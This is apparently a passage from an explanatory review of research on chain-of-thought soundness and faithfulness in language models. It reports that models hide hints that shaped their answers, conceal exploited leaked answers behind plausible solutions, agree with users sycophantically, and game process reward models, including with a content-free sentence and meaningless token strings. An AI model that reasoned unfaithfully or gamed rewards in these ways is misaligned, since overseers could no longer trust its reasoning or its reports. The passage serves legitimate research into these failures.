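The last example is circular: "Texas has more people than California because it is the most populous state. It is the most populous state because no other state has as many people." Each reason entails the claim it supports, and no statement contradicts another. But the final reason only restates the one before it, so the argument has no independent support. If the claim were true, the argument would be sound by the definition above, but it would still give nobody a reason to believe the claim. A program can catch this fault by requiring every claim to rest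 on a source or on something already established. Judging the steps without this rule is less reliable, and even the best process reward model in the original PRMBench study did much worse than people at detecting circular reasoning.

### How often right answers come with faulty chains

Annotators for ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) found a wrong step in 32.2% of the OlympiadBench solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

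In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists grade 5,062 proofs by six models. For 112 competition problems with a known answer, they kept only solutions with the right answer and graded the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers but differed greatly in how often their proofs were correct. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8%, but lowered o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof.

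Two graders of the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Grading errors could therefore explain much of Gemini's small loss, but not o3's. The models stated that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those were o3's.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement for 2026 models. It covers right answers that a model reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or generalising from a few cases, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. Eleven models answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, producing 3,528 solutions. Three of the models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) then voted on whether each solution was a shortcut. No model judged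 its own work, so when one of the three had written the solution, both of the others had to agree to flag it. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
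| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by correct answers but third when flagged solutions get no credit. The share of all solutions that the panel flagged rose with difficulty, from 2.2% for textbook problems to 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam.

Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in a labelled sample. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. With those error rates, the panel undercounts shortcuts only if the true rate is above about 30%, because below that false alarms outnumber misses. The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, but the low rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K3 still aren't necessarily underestimates.

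A shortcut can also be sound. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. Other shortcuts, such as recalling a chemical compound and checking that it fits one clue, don't prove the answer.

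Asking models to avoid shortcuts reduced their scores. Under the strictest prompt, which let models decline to answer, the three strongest models in the original run declined 22.5% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were right and not flagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from flagged solutions, though the models also lost some answers that they had derived properly.

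Small models do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 chains from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning in the chains for 50% to 69% of their right answers. The paper counts a chain as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on an automatic scale, so a different cut-off would change the rate.

On shorter questions, the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning can be modest for strong models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that depend on a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% correctly and gave correct reasoning for 89.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 97.8% and 93.7%.

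The strongest models can also write complete proofs of very hard problems. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), five models attempted the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A proof earned no points if it left any essential step unproved. A frontier model that had not written the proof graded it, and three past medallists reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems with both agent programs tested, while the other models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. High rates of faulty reasoning are therefore not inevitable, at least for a frontier model asked for a full proof.

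### Whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer

Lee and Hockenmaier describe one way in which a right answer can come with an invalid chain, where the model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes steps that have little to do with the guess. This raises the separate question of faithfulness. Nobody can settle it by reading the chain, so researchers change something in the prompt or the chain and observe the effect on the answer.

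In one type of experiment, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks. In some prompts, every worked example had "(A)" as its answer. In others, the user suggested an answer. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models often wrote arguments for that option. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

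Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

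Other experiments alter the chain itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with dots, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered text. On three of eight tasks, writing a chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, while on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain. The 2026 study of chemical reasoning described earlier found that answers were similarly independent of the chain.

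Cutting a chain short can also reveal a hidden shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is about models that exploit a loophole in a task, such as a leaked answer, and hide this by writing a plausible solution. A model that already has the answer can give it after only a small part of its chain, while a model that is working it out usually needs more.

Another method removes the content of a step from the model's parameters instead of from the text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this changed the predictions of four models on five multiple-choice datasets. This is a sign of faithfulness, because an answer that changes when a step's content is removed probably depended on that content, but the survey presents the result as evidence of unfaithfulness.

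Hint experiments have limits too. A chain that omits a hint is incomplete, but its other steps may still have influenced the answer. Most hints are also simple enough for a model to use without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was complex enough to require written reasoning, the chain nearly always revealed it.

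### Soundness without faithfulness, and the reverse

Suppose a user asks whether Texas or California has more people and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's California." The model writes the two correct figures, compares them and answers "California". This chain is sound, but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer whatever the figures were, to agree with the user.

In the original Texas chain, by contrast, the model may have recalled 39.53m and based its answer on comparing it with 39.24m. If correcting the first figure makes it answer "California", that is good evidence that the chain is faithful. But the chain is still unsound, because that figure is false. Consistency scores would be the same however the model reached its answer.

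One reply is that this doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is justified. Mathematicians do not reject a proof because its author guessed the theorem first and found the argument later. Anyone can check the premises and inferences in a written chain, whatever produced them. A user who has confirmed both population figures can rely on the comparison, even if the model's answer came only from a tendency to please users.

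The reply holds for a single conclusion that has been completely checked, but it does not help predict what the model will do next time. The model that agreed about California might also agree with a user who was sure about Texas.

A high score is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the check is incomplete, as it is for most consistency scores. An argument written to support a conclusion already chosen is more likely to contain the faults that a checker misses, because the writer can leave out an inconvenient fact or skip the step that fails. A score that catches half of all faults therefore gives less assurance about such an argument than about an honest attempt to work out the answer.

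### When invalid chains still improve answers

Several experiments found that models keep much of the benefit of a chain even when its steps are bad reasoning, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from good reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) put worked examples with invalid reasoning into prompts, and the models kept 80% to 90% of the performance they had with valid examples. The examples did not train the models, so they may have served mainly to show the format of an answer.

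Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long chains, which raised its score on AIME 2024 by 40 percentage points to 56.7%. Training on chains that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned to make attempts, check them and change approach more than it learned any particular fact or calculation.

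In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. The training data included the steps of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models produced. Models trained on correct steps often found a correct route after writing invalid ones. When the researchers instead paired each maze with the steps for a different maze, the models did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

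Even text without content can help a model reach the right answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to write a row of dots before answering. The models solved two artificial problems that they could not solve when they had to answer at once, presumably because the extra tokens gave them room for more computation. They needed special training to do this, so the result does not show that ordinary models use their chains in the same way.

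These results show that writing a chain can improve a model's answer even if the chain's reasoning is bad. The improvement can come from the structure of the chain or from extra computation, and neither requires each step to be true or to follow from earlier ones. The results do not show that chains are usually meaningless. Small models trained on mazes differ greatly from a frontier model writing a proof, and the order of the steps mattered a great deal in the experiment with long chains. But a right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, so anyone who wants to rely on those steps has to check them.

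### Using a score to select chains

Many systems generate several chains and keep the one with the highest score. This can improve the reasoning as well as the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of several hard problems and then choose one. People graded the results. The share of correct proofs was 26% without selection, 36% when the model chose by grading each proof separately, and 47% when it chose by comparing proofs in pairs in a tournament.

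Selection also favours chains whose faults the judge cannot detect. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound proofs and 5% of unsound ones. If half of the attempts are sound, 95% of the accepted proofs are sound. If only one attempt in a hundred is sound, that share falls to about 16%. The judge's acceptance is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the fewest attempts are sound.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that generated and checked many proofs of the 2026 IMO problems and submitted the best. Official graders awarded it 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had each estimated about 32. The jury did not correct the verifier's error, because both gave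 too much credit on those two problems.

The system accepted a proof during its search only if all 16 judgements were favourable. In a test on 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring only 12 favourable judgements raised the first rate to 25.4% and lowered the second to 30.9%. The strict rule made sense because a wrongly accepted proof ended the search, while a wrongly rejected one could still be improved or submitted later. But the labels of right and wrong came from a jury of other models, so the test could not reveal errors that all the models missed. One proof received full marks in all 24 judgements by three versions of Nemotron, but the jury scored it 0, and a counterexample refuted its result.

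Another approach is to build a new chain from what several chains have in common. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five chains per question, removed steps with unusual wording, linked the remaining steps in a graph and had the model write a new chain from it. With GPT-5.4-nano, this raised accuracy on OlympiadBench to 63.2%, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote on answers. They acknowledge that the method can strengthen an error that most of the chains share.

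The new chains also got higher ROSCOE scores, but another experiment in the same paper is a reason for caution. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, ROSCOE scores rose for all four models on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. ROSCOE's source text for this dataset included the correct option, so a chain could score higher by copying it. When the models had to find wrong steps in a separate test, having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

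### Using a score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A consistency score can serve as the reward, and several groups report gains. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to reward a step only if it is valid, agrees with the steps accepted so far and is not already implied by them. The last condition stops a model from collecting rewards by repeating itself. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the best result was 15.43 percentage points above the strongest method that rewarded only answers. On AR-LSAT, which uses questions from a law school admission test, the largest gain was 11.39 points.

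*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also uses formal checks, and requires each step to list the statements it depends on and the logical rule it applies. This exposes errors such as inferring from "managers have access" that Alex, who is not a manager, lacks access. The method improved answers on three benchmarks. It also made more of the reasoning formally checkable, but the training rewarded something close to that.

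A weaker score can rise even when the reasoning doesn't improve. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, using the score from one of two process reward models as the only reward. With Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other reward model, from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

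The model trained with the Qwen scorer learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The scorer checks for wrong steps and gives the chain the score of its worst step. This sentence contains no mathematics, and so no wrong step, which earns it the highest score.

With Skywork, the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to a new set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording reduced it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it is poor evidence of better mathematics because accuracy was near zero in training.

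The experiment was a severe test because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its score with correct solutions. The size of the scorer may also matter. The researchers searched for meaningless strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, these strings raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924, but they raised a larger version's average only from 0.320 to 0.377 and slightly lowered the Qwen scorer's.

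Kim and Yang saw similar failures before they found the reward that improved their model's accuracy. When they rewarded only their score for argument structure, the chains shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote longer, well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant to the question. The model stayed on the subject only when they added a reward for correct answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports the same two extremes in mathematics, where some trained models add many correct but unnecessary steps and others write very few, and neither group gives better answers.

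Accuracy can also decline late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The chains had become formulaic and detached from the task, but the evaluator still approved them.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. But known answers do more to maintain the accuracy of the final answers than the quality of the steps.
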